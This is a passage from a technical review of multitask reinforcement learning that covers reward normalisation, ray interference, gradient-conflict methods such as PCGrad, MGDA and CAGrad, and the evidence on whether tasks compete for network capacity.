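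*OneThinker* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on image and video tasks using a compromise between standard GRPO and no division. It divided rewards by a running standard deviation for each task, much as PopArt does, but had no critic and so didn't need PopArt's correction to the last layer. The model beat otherwise similar models trained with either alternative in all six task categories. On object tracking it scored 73.0, against 65.5 with standard GRPO and 67.8 with no division, but in most categories its lead over the better alternative was below 4 points.

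Other results are less impressive or harder to interpret. *AgentRL* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2025) trained a model on five tasks, including online shopping and database queries, and normalised the advantages within each task. The average success rate was 65.0% with the full method, 60.7% without a second technique that encourages exploration, and 59.4% without normalisation. Normalisation added 5.6 points if the last comparison removed only normalisation, but 1.3 points if it removed both techniques. *GoLongRL* (Lv, Mei et al., 2026) combined normalisation by task with extra weight on hard problems, and trained on long-document tasks with nine types of reward. The average score of its smaller model rose from 62.2 to 63.0.

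All these gains are much smaller than PopArt's on Atari. One likely reason is that rewards for language models tend to lie in a narrow range, often between 0 and 1, so there is less imbalance to correct.

### Ray interference

A task can also dominate when every reward has the same scale, because in reinforcement learning the agent's own behaviour produces its training data. The agent gets regular examples of success on tasks it already does fairly well at, but it can learn almost nothing from tasks it always fails.

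*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) showed how this feedback can stall learning when tasks also interfere. Its simplest example has two situations and two buttons. Button 1 is correct in situation 1 and button 2 in situation 2, and a correct press earns a reward of 1. The policy has a separate weight for each situation and a shared weight that makes button 1 more likely in both.

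Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be the probabilities of pressing the correct button in each situation. If the agent learns from its own choices in very small steps, $J_1$ changes at the rate

$$\dot J_1 = 2u_1^2 - u_1 u_2, \qquad \text{where } u_k = J_k(1-J_k),$$

and the formula for $J_2$ is the same with the two probabilities exchanged. The first term is the progress that the agent makes from practising the first situation. The second is the harm done through the shared weight by practising the other.

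Suppose $J_1$ is 0.1 and $J_2$ is 0.5, so that $u_1$ is 0.09 and $u_2$ is 0.25. Then $J_1$ changes at a rate of $0.0162 - 0.0225 = -0.0063$, while $J_2$ changes at $0.125 - 0.0225 = 0.1025$. The agent improves in the situation where it was already ahead and gets worse in the other. Schaul and colleagues call this a winner-take-all region. The harm fades once the agent has almost mastered the second situation, but the first may still be slow to learn, because the first term in its rate of change is 0.0162 when $J_1$ is 0.1 but about 0.0002 when $J_1$ is 0.01. Overall performance then stays on a plateau for a long time.

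The effect requires both conditions. When Schaul and colleagues removed the shared weight, the winner-take-all regions disappeared. When they kept it but told the network the correct button every time, as in supervised learning, the gradients interfered just as much but learning did not plateau. With eight situations, agents typically learned a few together and then the rest one at a time, and each plateau lasted far longer than the one before.

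It is less clear how often this happens in large networks. Schaul and colleagues stress that plateaus are not universal in deep reinforcement learning and cite IMPALA's multitask runs, which had no visible plateaus. Positive transfer may have outweighed the interference, or population-based training may have hidden it by copying whichever agents were making progress.

Recent experiments suggest that language models are vulnerable to interference from easier problems. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 256 mathematics problems that it had failed to solve in 128 attempts each. Adding 256 easier problems sped up early progress on the hard ones, but the model then levelled off at a lower performance on them than when it trained on the hard problems alone. In a smaller experiment with one hard problem and one easy one, an unrelated easy problem greatly slowed learning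 of the hard one, while a related easy problem slowed it less. Before training, the model solved both easy problems about equally often, so their difficulty doesn't explain the difference. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) also found that training concentrated on problems the model could already solve and could reduce its ability to solve others.

Ray interference makes it harder to infer separate mechanisms from uneven progress. An agent might learn tasks one after another because they need different skills, or because it happened to start slightly ahead on one of them.

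### What rescaling cannot repair

Normalisation doesn't help with a task on which the agent never earns a reward, because the returns are all zero and stay zero when divided by any scale. The same is true in GRPO when every answer to a prompt fails, since each reward equals the average and there is no difference to rescale. Qu and colleagues changed the data instead, showing the model the opening of a human solution to some of the hard problems. The model could then sometimes finish the solution and earn a reward, and it became better at solving the same problems without the help.

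Even where rewards exist, PopArt may handle large ones better than small ones. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) reports a test on Catch, a simple game, with rewards multiplied by different factors. At 1,000 times the normal scale, an actor-critic agent scored 0.996 with PopArt and 0.002 without it. At one-thousandth of the normal scale, it scored below 0.01 with or without PopArt. This may be because a single huge return raises PopArt's running scale immediately, whereas with tiny returns the scale can only shrink slowly from its starting value.

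PopArt is also limited because it does not rescale the other factor in the policy update, $\nabla \log \pi$. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, trained language models with GRPO's normalised advantages and sampled every task equally often. The squared gradient for programming was still up to 15 times as large as that for mathematics. In a second set of tasks, the squared gradient for basic arithmetic was up to 33 times as large as those for the others. Tasks with advantages of similar size had very different gradients.

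These large gradients did not correspond to larger gains in reward. Programming had among the smallest gains, and arithmetic had the smallest in the second half of training. Wu and colleagues also tried sampling tasks with large gradients more often. For their largest model, this lowered average accuracy from 62.0% to 60.5% on the mixed tasks and from 69.7% to 66.0% on the mathematical ones. Equalising the gradients might therefore help, but they did not test that.

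Equal influence may not be the right aim either. *Entropy Pacing Policy Optimization for Multi-Task Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that normalising advantages by task ignores how much exploration each task still needs and how far its policy has developed. Normalisation also leaves the direction of each gradient unchanged, because it only divides the gradient by a positive number. If two tasks need opposite changes to the same weight, normalisation can make those changes equal in size, so that they cancel out.

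## Conflicting gradients and the methods that alter them

Two task gradients conflict when they point more than 90 degrees apart. Researchers measure this with the cosine similarity:

$$\cos\phi_{12} = \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\|g_1\| \, \|g_2\|}$$

*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines two tasks' gradients, $g_1$ and $g_2$, as conflicting when the cosine of the angle between them is below zero. The cosine is $\frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\|g_1\| \|g_2\|}$, where $g_1 \cdot g_2$ is the result of multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the products, and $\|g\|$ is the length of a gradient. It is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are exactly opposite.

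A small step of size $t$ against task 1's gradient $g_1$ changes task 2's loss by about $-t \, (g_1 \cdot g_2)$, where $g_2$ is task 2's gradient, so task 2's loss rises when the dot product is negative. For example, if a network has two shared weights and the gradients are $g_1 = (4, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-1, 1)$, their dot product is −4 and their cosine is −0.71, an angle of 135 degrees. A step of size 0.01 for task 1 alone lowers task 1's loss by about 0.16 and raises task 2's by about 0.04.

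### Why conflict alone need not do harm

Training on the plain summed loss adds the two gradients, which gives $(3, 1)$. A step of 0.01 then lowers task 1's loss by about 0.12 and raises task 2's by about 0.02, so the summed loss falls by about 0.10. A small enough step $t$ never raises the summed loss, however badly the gradients conflict, because that loss changes by about $-t \, \|g_1 + g_2\|^2$, which can't be positive. Yu and colleagues accept this and say that conflict isn't detrimental on its own.

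Conflict is also unavoidable at the end of training if the tasks require a compromise. In the earlier one-weight example, the summed loss $(w-2)^2 + (w+1)^2$ is lowest at $w = 0.5$, where the two tasks' gradients are −3 and 3. The gradients conflict even though $w$ is already at its best value. Frequent conflict late in training may therefore only mean that the network has reached the best available compromise.

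### Three conditions that together do harm

Yu and colleagues proposed that conflicting gradients harm learning when they also differ greatly in size and the loss has high positive curvature. They call this combination the "tragic triad".

The difference in size determines whether one task loses out. If two conflicting gradients have the same length, their sum lowers both losses to first order, except when they are exactly opposite. In the example, task 2's loss rises only because task 1's gradient is nearly three times as long. Yu and colleagues measure how similar two lengths are by

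$$\Phi = \frac{2 \, \|g_1\| \, \|g_2\|}{\|g_1\|^2 + \|g_2\|^2},$$

which is 1 for equal lengths and approaches 0 as they diverge. Here it is 0.63.

Curvature can determine whether the summed loss falls. A gradient gives the slope of the loss only at the starting point. If the loss curves upwards along the step, the favoured task's loss falls less than the slope predicts and the other task's loss rises more. Suppose the step size is 0.1, so that the slopes predict a fall of 1.2 for task 1 and a rise of 0.2 for task 2. If curvature adds 0.7 to each loss, task 1's loss falls by only 0.5 and task 2's rises by 0.9, so the summed loss rises by 0.4.

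A smaller step would prevent this but could make learning very slow. Yu and colleagues built an example with two weights in which each task's loss forms a deep, curved valley. Adam, a widely used optimiser, reached the bottom of one valley and stalled there. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar example in which the weights jump back and forth between the steep walls without moving along the floor.

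To look for the triad in a real network, Yu and colleagues trained an agent on two Meta-World tasks, reaching for a point and pressing a button from above. The curvature was positive throughout the first 100 iterations. When the gradients conflicted, their cosine was usually below $-\Phi$, meaning that the conflict was strong relative to their difference in size. Cosines below this threshold became less common as soon as the agent began to learn the second task.

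Yu and colleagues suggest that the triad may determine whether their method helps. The pattern fits that explanation but would also fit others. An agent that earns no useful reward on one of two tasks will probably have very unequal gradients, whatever the reason for its failure.

### How PCGrad works

PCGrad ("projecting conflicting gradients") removes the conflicting part of each gradient before adding them up:

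1. Compute a separate gradient for each task in the current batch.
2. For each task $i$, go through the other tasks in random order. If $g_i$ conflicts with the original gradient $g_j$ of another task, replace it:

$$g_i \leftarrow g_i - \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\|g_j\|^2} \, g_j$$

3. Add the altered gradients and pass the sum to the optimiser.

The subtraction makes $g_i$ orthogonal to $g_j$, so a step along $g_i$ no longer affects task $j$ to first order. Gradients that don't conflict stay unchanged, which preserves any positive transfer between tasks.

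In the example, $g_1 \cdot g_2$ is −4, the squared length of $g_2$ is 2 and the squared length of $g_1$ is 16. The altered gradients are

$$g_1' = (4, 0) + \tfrac{4}{2}(-1, 1) = (2, 2), \qquad g_2' = (-1, 1) + \tfrac{4}{16}(4, 0) = (0, 1).$$

Their sum is $(2, 3)$. A step of 0.01 now lowers task 1's loss by about 0.08 and task 2's by about 0.01.

The summed loss, however, falls by only 0.09, compared with 0.10 for the plain sum, so projection has no advantage on this loss when steps are very small. Its advantage has to come from larger steps and curvature. Yu and colleagues prove that, for two tasks, one PCGrad step reaches a summed loss at least as low as one plain step if the cosine is at or below $-\Phi$, the curvature is high enough and the step is large enough.

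"Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning" proves that PCGrad converges for two tasks with convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) losses, provided the step is small enough for how sharply the losses curve. It converges either to the lowest summed loss or to a point where the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. In the second case, each projection removes the whole gradient, so training stops and can leave the agent with a worse result.

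The example with one weight shows how this can happen, because any two conflicting gradients then point in exactly opposite directions. At $w = 0$ the gradients are −4 and 2, both projections give zero, and the weight never moves. The summed loss stays at 5, although it would be 4.5 at $w = 0.5$. PCGrad would also stop at any other weight between −1 and 2.

Yu and colleagues reply that two gradients will hardly ever be exactly opposite in practice, because a network has many weights and its gradients are estimated from small, noisy batches. Learning could still be slow when the gradients are nearly opposite, but Yu and colleagues report that they did not see this in their experiments.

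### MGDA and CAGrad

Other methods choose a different compromise between the tasks. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Sener and Koltun (2018) adapted to deep networks in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, looks for a direction that improves every task. It considers all weighted averages of the task gradients and picks the shortest:

$$\min_{\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_K} \Big\| \sum_i \alpha_i g_i \Big\|^2 \quad \text{with } \alpha_i \ge 0 \text{ and } \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

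If the shortest weighted average of the task gradients isn't zero, a small step against it lowers every loss. If it is zero, no direction improves all the tasks to first order, and the algorithm stops at what is called a Pareto-stationary point. This point may also be Pareto-optimal, meaning no other setting of the network parameters improves one task without making another worse.

For two tasks, the weight on the first gradient has a simple formula:

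$$\alpha = \frac{(g_2 - g_1) \cdot g_2}{\|g_1 - g_2\|^2},$$

with any result below 0 or above 1 moved to the nearer limit. In the example this is 6/26, or about 0.23, so task 2 gets a weight of 0.77 and the direction is about $(0.15, 0.77)$. Both losses then fall at the same rate. MGDA thus gives more weight to the smaller gradient, the opposite of what happens in a plain sum.

MGDA's drawback is that there are usually many Pareto-optimal points, and it can stop at any of them. In the one-weight example, every value between −1 and 2 is Pareto-optimal, including −1, where task B is perfect and task A has a loss of 9. Liu and colleagues designed conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad) to avoid this. It stays close to the average gradient $g_0$ and, within that limit, chooses the direction $d$ that does most for the task that benefits least:

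$$\max_d \, \min_i \; g_i \cdot d \quad \text{with } \|d - g_0\| \le c \, \|g_0\|$$

The researcher sets $c$. When $c$ is 0, CAGrad is ordinary gradient descent on the average loss, and when $c$ is very large, it approaches MGDA. Liu and colleagues prove that, for smooth losses and a suitable step size, any $c$ below 1 leads to a point where the gradient of the average loss is zero (a stationary point).

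The following table applies all four rules to the same pair of gradients and shows, to first order, how much each loss falls per unit of distance moved.

| Rule | Direction | Task 1 | Task 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (3, 1) | 3.79 | −0.63 | 3.16 |
| CAGrad, $c = 0.5$ | (0.94, 1.06) | 2.66 | 0.08 | 2.74 |
| PCGrad | (2, 3) | 2.22 | 0.28 | 2.50 |
| MGDA | (0.15, 0.77) | 0.78 | 0.78 | 1.57 |

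The plain sum has the highest total because it is the steepest direction for the summed loss. The other rules all lower the total to protect task 2.

Another approach leaves the gradients alone and changes when each task trains. In *Graph Coloring for Multi-Task Learning*, Patapati and Noronha (2025) keep a running average of each task's gradient, sort the tasks into groups without strong conflicts, and train one group at each step. They recompute the groups regularly because task relations change during training. Strongly conflicting tasks then never share a step, although one group's step can still undo some of another's progress.

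### Early results on Meta-World

Yu and colleagues tested PCGrad on Meta-World with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns from a large store of past experience. With PCGrad, the agent learned all 10 tasks in MT10 and about 70% of the 50 tasks in MT50. With a single shared policy and no projection, it learned fewer than half of the tasks in either set, and it still learned no more than half when each task had its own output layer.

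Specialists eventually did as well as the multitask agent trained with PCGrad, but they needed about 2 million more samples on MT10 and 15 million more on MT50. The multitask agent therefore learned these tasks from less data, which is a form of positive transfer.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether PCGrad works only by changing the length of the update. One version used PCGrad's direction with the original length, and another used its length with the original direction. Both did worse than full PCGrad, and the version that changed only the length did much worse. PCGrad's gains therefore seem to depend on the change in direction, not just the change in length.

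Liu and colleagues later compared more methods on the same two sets, with ten runs of each. The figures are mean success rates.

| Method | MT10 | MT50 |
|---|---|---|
| One shared agent | 49% | 36% |
| Shared agent with an output layer per task | 61% | 45% |
| PCGrad | 72% | 50% |
| CAGrad | 83% | 52% |
| One specialist per task | 90% | 74% |

On MT10, CAGrad closed most of the gap between the shared agent and the specialists (34 of 41 points). On MT50 it closed less than half (16 of 38), and its lead over PCGrad was within the margin of error. PCGrad's score on MT10 was well below the complete success that Yu and colleagues reported, which suggests that details of the set-up have a large effect.

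### The case for the plain summed loss

These results depend on a fair test of the plain summed loss. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, argue that this loss, which they call "unitary scalarization", had not been tested fairly. They noticed that this baseline scored considerably lower in Yu and colleagues' experiments than in another study, and believe this was because Yu and colleagues did not normalise the rewards.

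Kurin and colleagues therefore reran SAC on MT10 and MT50 with three standard improvements from single-task learning. They enlarged the replay buffer to 4 million steps, added a small penalty on large weights in the actor, and divided each reward by the standard deviation of that task's rewards. The earlier study had normalised rewards with a moving average as they arrived, so similar transitions could be stored with very different rewards. Kurin and colleagues stored the raw rewards and normalised them only when sampling a batch.

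Every method used the larger store, the normalised rewards and the same network, in which all tasks shared all the weights. The strength of the weight penalty was chosen separately for each method on MT10 and kept for MT50. Each method was run ten times.

None of the specialised methods significantly outperformed the plain summed loss on either set. PCGrad's average was slightly higher on MT50, but the difference could be due to chance. A PCGrad run on MT50 took about nine days, compared with about 15 hours for the summed loss, because PCGrad computes a separate gradient for every task instead of a single gradient for the sum.

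Kurin and colleagues show mathematically that PCGrad amounts to reweighting each task's loss at every step. In the example above, its direction $(2, 3)$ equals $1.25 \, g_1 + 3 \, g_2$, so it favours the task with the smaller gradient. They speculate that this reweighting partly corrects for differences in the scale of returns, and expect that PopArt would have a similar effect with less computation. If so, some of the apparent benefit of removing conflict came from reducing task dominance. This is plausible because they used the first version of Meta-World, whose rewards are less evenly scaled than those of the second.

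Their supervised experiments raise further doubts about conflict as the cause. On CelebA, where a network recognises 40 facial attributes, the plain summed loss and PCGrad both reached 90.9% accuracy. A method that gives each task a random weight at every step, without checking for conflict, reached 91.0%.

Another method, GradDrop, randomly discards parts of gradients depending on whether the tasks' gradients differ in sign. Kurin and colleagues tested a version that ignored the signs, and its results on CelebA closely matched the original's. They suggest, as a partial explanation, that many of these methods help by reducing overfitting, because the methods add noise or stop short of the lowest training loss.

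Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, although they tuned the task weights instead of keeping them equal. They trained networks to translate from English into two languages at once, and kept the networks small to make interference worse. For French and Chinese, they tried nine fixed proportions of training data, from 10% to 90% French, and plotted the best trade-offs between the two languages. The results of PCGrad, MGDA and the other methods all fell on the same curve.

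The task weights these methods produced hardly changed during most runs, so they were effectively fixed. For French and Romanian, which had much less training data, a fixed ratio near 30 to 70 gave better translations than any of the specialised methods.

Xin and colleagues also found a weakness in the usual way of testing new methods. Researchers often try only three step sizes, each ten times the last. When such a grid was shifted slightly, the standard deviation of the best result was six to seven times as large as when a run was repeated with different random starts. A new method can therefore beat a baseline convincingly over many repeated runs only because the grid happened to suit it.

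There are good replies to both studies. Tuning the weights by trial and error is easy for two languages but impractical for 50 robot tasks, and Xin and colleagues concede that their own search would take too much computation in many cases. A method that finds reasonable weights in a single run could be useful even if some fixed weights would work just as well. Xin and colleagues also tested only supervised learning and say that reinforcement learning is an open question.

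The reinforcement learning evidence from Kurin and colleagues is direct, but it comes from one benchmark and one algorithm and does not include CAGrad. Finding no significant difference over ten runs also doesn't prove that the methods are equal. They acknowledge that the plain summed loss may do worse in some settings.

### MTBench and the role of the critic

More recent evidence comes from MTBench, a benchmark that Joshi, Xu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks*. It simulates thousands of robots at once on a graphics processor, which reduces training from days to hours. It contains 20 obstacle courses for a four-legged robot and new versions of the 50 Meta-World tasks.

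Most of its tests use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an actor-critic algorithm that learns from newly collected experience and limits how much each update can change the policy. Joshi and colleagues found that the choice between PPO and SAC mattered more than any multitask method. The table shows success rates on the Meta-World tasks after 1 billion frames, over ten runs, with 95% confidence intervals.

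| Method | MT10, interval | MT50, mean and interval |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 87.0–88.0% | 63.3% (60.9–65.4) |
| PCGrad | 83.2–88.3% | 59.7% (55.5–64.1) |
| CAGrad | 79.2–86.3% | 67.7% (64.8–70.5) |
| FAMO | 82.5–91.6% | 74.5% (73.3–75.8) |
| Output layer per task | 81.4–88.2% | 74.0% (71.5–76.6) |
| PPO without a critic | 88.3–94.0% | 74.5% (73.3–75.6) |

The figures reported by Joshi and colleagues don't support their conclusion that resolving gradient conflict consistently improves performance. PCGrad's average on MT50 is lower than plain PPO's, and CAGrad is clearly worse than plain PPO on MT10. On the obstacle courses, PCGrad's average is ahead by at most 1.5 percentage points.

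FAMO has the best result of the three gradient methods on MT50, but it adjusts task weights and doesn't compute a separate gradient for each task. Its success is better evidence for balancing tasks than for projecting gradients. Giving each task its own output layer did about as well, without changing any gradients.

Joshi and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between all pairs of task gradients, separately for the actor and the critic, and found conflict in the critic but no similar conflict in the actor. When they removed the critic and used complete returns instead, success on MT50 rose from 63.3% to 74.5%.

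That improvement may have another cause, because removing the critic also removes any errors in its estimates, whether or not these came from conflict between tasks. But if most conflict does occur in the critic, it is weak evidence about whether the tasks need different ways of choosing actions. Two tasks could share a single mechanism for reaching goals and still require very different predictions from the critic because their rewards differ.

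### Projection with priorities

Researchers have also used projection within single tasks. A robot's reward is usually the sum of several terms, some for completing the task and others for moving smoothly or saving energy, and these terms can have conflicting gradients. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (Munn, Tidd et al., 2025) adapts PCGrad to this case. Its critic has a separate output for each term, so the method can compute a gradient for each. If a term for completing the task conflicts with one for style or efficiency, the method alters only the style or efficiency gradient. When two terms have the same priority, it uses ordinary PCGrad.

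In the earlier example, with task 1 as the priority, this rule keeps $g_1 = (4, 0)$ and changes $g_2$ to $(0, 1)$. Their sum, $(4, 1)$, improves task 1 faster than the plain sum does but makes task 2 worse. The method therefore protects whichever goals the designer ranks first and is not designed to be fair to the rest.

Munn and colleagues compared the method with ordinary PPO on 13 robot tasks, with ten runs each. It had the higher average reward on 10 tasks, and the average improvement across all 13 was 4.6%. Most of this came from two tasks, a running humanoid (19%) and a two-legged robot that has to walk and handle objects (34%). Average reward on the other 11 improved by only about 0.6%.

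The improvements tended to be larger on tasks with more conflict (rank correlation 0.74). This is some of the better evidence that conflict itself does harm. But the measure of conflict was the number of pairs of terms with conflicting gradients, and a task with more terms has more pairs. The correlation could therefore partly reflect how complicated the tasks are.

Priorities made no difference to the average on these 13 tasks, where a version without them improved by 4.8%. Munn and colleagues also tested two sets of harder tasks, with up to six further goals, such as running with a long stride or throwing with little energy. On these, the method with priorities beat PPO by an average of 41%, while the version without them did 17% worse than PPO. Deciding which goal should take priority seems to have mattered more in those tasks than removing conflict.

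### What a measured conflict is evidence of

When a network learns several tasks, it is easy to find task gradients with negative cosine similarity, but much harder to show that this conflict causes poor results. An ideal experiment would remove the conflict and change nothing else. PCGrad doesn't do this, because it also changes the relative weight of the tasks and, with more than two tasks, adds noise by projecting gradients in a random order. Either change could improve learning by itself. Kurin and colleagues tested methods that weight tasks at random or ignore gradient signs, and their results suggest that, at least in supervised learning, such changes can account for much of PCGrad's benefit.

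The cosine can also misrepresent how tasks are related. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) examined this in networks that predict several properties of molecules. When all the tasks used the same molecules, the similarity of their gradients closely matched how the tasks were related, with a correlation of 0.94 on one dataset. The match grew steadily worse as the tasks shared fewer molecules. With no overlap, the cosine reflects differences between the sets of molecules instead.

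This is a serious problem for reinforcement learning, where tasks almost never share the same data. An agent sees different states when opening a drawer than when pressing a button, and its policy affects which states it sees. Two tasks' gradients could conflict because the agent is currently practising them in different situations, even if the same skill would solve both. Interference also depends on the training method. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) finds much less gradient interference in language models under reinforcement learning than under supervised fine-tuning.

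A conflict between gradients at one setting of the weights is therefore weak evidence that an agent needs a separate mechanism for each task, because other weights may still work well for all of them. The methods that alter gradients also do not eliminate negative transfer. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, specialists still scored 22 points higher than the best of these methods on MT50. One possible reason is that the shared network was too small for 50 tasks. In Xin and colleagues' translation experiments, using a deeper network took about as much computing time as calculating separate gradients, and it improved results for both languages.

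## Whether tasks compete for network capacity

A natural explanation of negative transfer is that a network large enough for one task may be too small for 50. This explanation often conflates a capacity shortage, where no setting of the network's weights would let it do all the tasks well, with a training failure, where a good setting exists but training doesn't find it.

The difference between a capacity shortage and a training failure matters for whether the tasks require one competence or many. If 50 tasks could all use the same mechanism, it would presumably need little more capacity than a mechanism for one task. A capacity shortage would therefore be some evidence that the tasks need separate mechanisms of some kind, while a training failure would be much weaker evidence.

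### A network small enough to show both

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations*, trained tiny networks on strings of four binary digits. The two easy tasks were to report the first digit and to report the third. The two harder ones were to say whether the first two digits differ and whether the last two differ. Each network learned one task about the first half of the string and one about the second half, using a shared layer of 1 to 20 units. Wu and colleagues trained a separate network for each of the four possible pairs of tasks, 100 times at each width.

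With three units, none of the 100 runs learned all four pairs. With four units 53 did, with five units 95 did, and with seven or more units all of them did. The successful runs with four units prove that suitable weights exist at that width, so the other 47 were training failures. The results with three units suggest a capacity shortage, but failed runs alone can't prove that no suitable weights exist.

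This suggests a test for larger agents. Researchers could train a specialist for each task and then train one network to copy them all by supervised learning. If that network played well at a size where training on reward had failed, then a lack of capacity did not cause the failure. *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (Nauman, Cygan and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers of practical systems often build general agents this way because training one directly on many tasks is so unreliable.

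### A proposed criterion from physics

Wu and colleagues also propose a statistical test, which they adapt from Bell's theorem in quantum physics. Let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be the results on the two tasks about the first half of the string, and $B_1$ and $B_2$ the results on the other two, with +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. $E_{ij}$ is the average of $A_i B_j$ for the network that learned that pair. The test statistic is

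$$S = E_{11} + E_{12} + E_{21} - E_{22}.$$

If each task's results were the same whichever partner it trained with, the four products for any input would add up to $A_1(B_1 + B_2) + A_2(B_1 - B_2)$. One bracket is always 0 and the other is 2 or −2, so $S$ could not exceed 2. A value above 2 means that some task's results depend on its partner.

In the tiny networks, $S$ peaked at an average of 2.31 with three units and settled at 2.00 with seven or more. Wu and colleagues found similar peaks in some larger networks, including an 8-billion-weight language model to which they added small trainable modules.

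However, the statistic doesn't work as a test for a capacity shortage. With four units it averaged 2.04, significantly above 2 according to Wu and colleagues, even though more than half of the runs found good weights. With one or two units it stayed below 2, even though no run learned all the pairs. Wu and colleagues accept that a value above 2 can come from too little capacity or from tasks affecting each other's training, and that a value below 2 doesn't show that capacity is sufficient.

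The test also needs a separate network for every pair of tasks, because a single network with all four outputs can never exceed 2. Wu and colleagues tried it only on supervised tasks with right and wrong answers, and it is unclear how to apply it to returns. The test is better understood as a way to detect interference, whatever the cause.

### What a larger network can reveal

Most of the evidence on whether tasks compete for capacity comes from varying the size of the network. If negative transfer comes from a shortage of capacity, it should shrink as the network grows, disappear once the network is large enough, and return if researchers add more tasks. If it comes from a training failure, a larger network may not help, but a better training method might help at the same size.

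Enlarging the network is an imperfect test of whether tasks compete for capacity, because larger networks are often easier to optimise and so can also reduce training failures. Specialists may gain from size as well. Suppose a larger network raises a multitask agent's success rate from 50% to 70%, and equally large specialists improve from 60% to 80%. The multitask agent has improved, but transfer is −10 points at both sizes.

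The comparison also depends on the relative sizes of the networks. If the multitask agent matches specialists whose networks are each as large as the shared one, it does so with much less capacity per task, so a shortage of capacity is unlikely to be what limits it. If the shared network is many times larger than each specialist's, a good result may only reflect the extra weights.

A decline in performance as networks grow is easier to interpret. A wider plain network can do anything a narrower one can, since its extra weights could all be zero, so if it performs worse, the cause must lie in training. Nauman and colleagues found that larger plain critics did worse than smaller ones on nine tasks for a simulated humanoid robot, both when agents trained on one task and when they trained on all nine.

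### Wider networks on Meta-World

Plain networks do benefit from size on Meta-World. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) tested three specialised multitask architectures to see whether they had improved results through their design or just by having more weights. Soft modularisation mixes the outputs of several modules in proportions that depend on the task. PaCo builds each task's weights by combining shared sets of weights. MOORE trains several parallel sub-networks to learn different features. In McLean and colleagues' own runs, MOORE had the highest success rates of the three, at 83.2% on MT10 and 72.0% on MT50.

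The next comparison used a plain network with three hidden layers and a separate output layer for each task, widened until it had about as many weights as each specialised design. Every agent trained for 2 million steps per task, and each experiment had ten runs. The plain network matched or beat all three specialised designs. Widening it further improved performance, with diminishing returns.

Much of the apparent benefit of separating the tasks therefore came from extra weights. But McLean and colleagues did not train specialists of any size, so we can't tell from their results whether the larger networks had less negative transfer.

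They also tested which part of the agent needs the extra capacity. Starting from an actor and a critic with layers 1,024 units wide, they narrowed one or the other to 400 or 200 units and trained on MT10. Narrowing the actor made little difference, but the agent did much worse with a narrower critic. McLean and colleagues suggest that the critic needs more capacity because it has to estimate returns for many different tasks.

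This fits the finding by Joshi and colleagues that gradients conflict in the critic but not in the actor. Here too, predicting returns seems to need more capacity than choosing actions, since an actor only 200 units wide could apparently handle all of MT10. However, the ten tasks are very similar, and earlier research found that critics benefit more from size than actors in single-task training too, so the difference may have little to do with learning many tasks.

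### Capacity that a network has but doesn't use

A network's plasticity is its ability to keep learning from new data. Networks can lose plasticity during long training runs, and may then fail at tasks they were large enough to learn. One common sign is a rise in the number of dormant neurons, units whose output is close to zero for almost every input.

McLean and colleagues counted dormant neurons in networks of different sizes. On MT10, larger networks had more of them, and the widest, with layers of 4,096 units, had the most. On MT50, networks of every size had almost none. Large networks kept more of their units active when they trained on more tasks, and results from an intermediate set of 25 tasks fit this pattern. McLean and colleagues conclude that training on a variety of tasks protects plasticity.

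The dormant neurons in the MT10 result may also be units that the network never needed, rather than units it has lost the ability to use. Ten easy tasks may not require 4,096 units per layer, and success rates on MT10 rose with network size despite the dormant neurons.

Training on more tasks doesn't always protect plasticity. Pu and colleagues trained one network on eight Atari games, which differ from one another far more than the Meta-World tasks do. The network learned Pong steadily, but its scores in Seaquest and Chopper Command rose at first and then collapsed, while the share of dormant neurons jumped. They think that gradients from the easier games overwhelmed those from the others, and that the network lost the variety of features it needed. A training failure seems more likely than other games taking over capacity that Seaquest had been using, because a network with many dormant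 neurons has capacity to spare.

Obando-Ceron and colleagues studied unused capacity on MMBench, a suite of 200 tasks including locomotion, robot manipulation, navigation and arcade games. Their agent, MR.Q, learns an internal description of each state by predicting the next description, the reward and whether the episode will end. It uses these predictions only to give the network more to learn from than the reward alone, not to plan.

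To test whether predictive learning helps, Obando-Ceron and colleagues compared MR.Q with an agent that lacked it and received the raw state. They counted how many independent directions accounted for 95% of the variance in each agent's features. On two groups of tasks, the counts were 89 and 66 for MR.Q but only 21 and 15 for the other agent, which also had far more dormant neurons in its critic. MR.Q scored higher in three of the four domains and about the same in the other.

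These results suggest that a better training signal can make a network use more of its capacity. But the comparison also changed the architecture, because the simpler agent had no encoder. In the main experiments, MR.Q was compared with Newt, another multitask agent, which learns a model of its environments and uses it to plan. Across all 200 tasks, MR.Q learned faster at first (0.11 against 0.08 on a normalised scale after 2 million steps), but the two ended with similar scores. The main experiments included no specialists, so they don't measure transfer.

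### Large critics and specialists of equal size

Nauman and colleagues provide the best test of the capacity hypothesis, because they trained specialists with the same network and settings as the multitask agent. They call their method BRC, for "bigger, regularized, categorical". It has three main parts:

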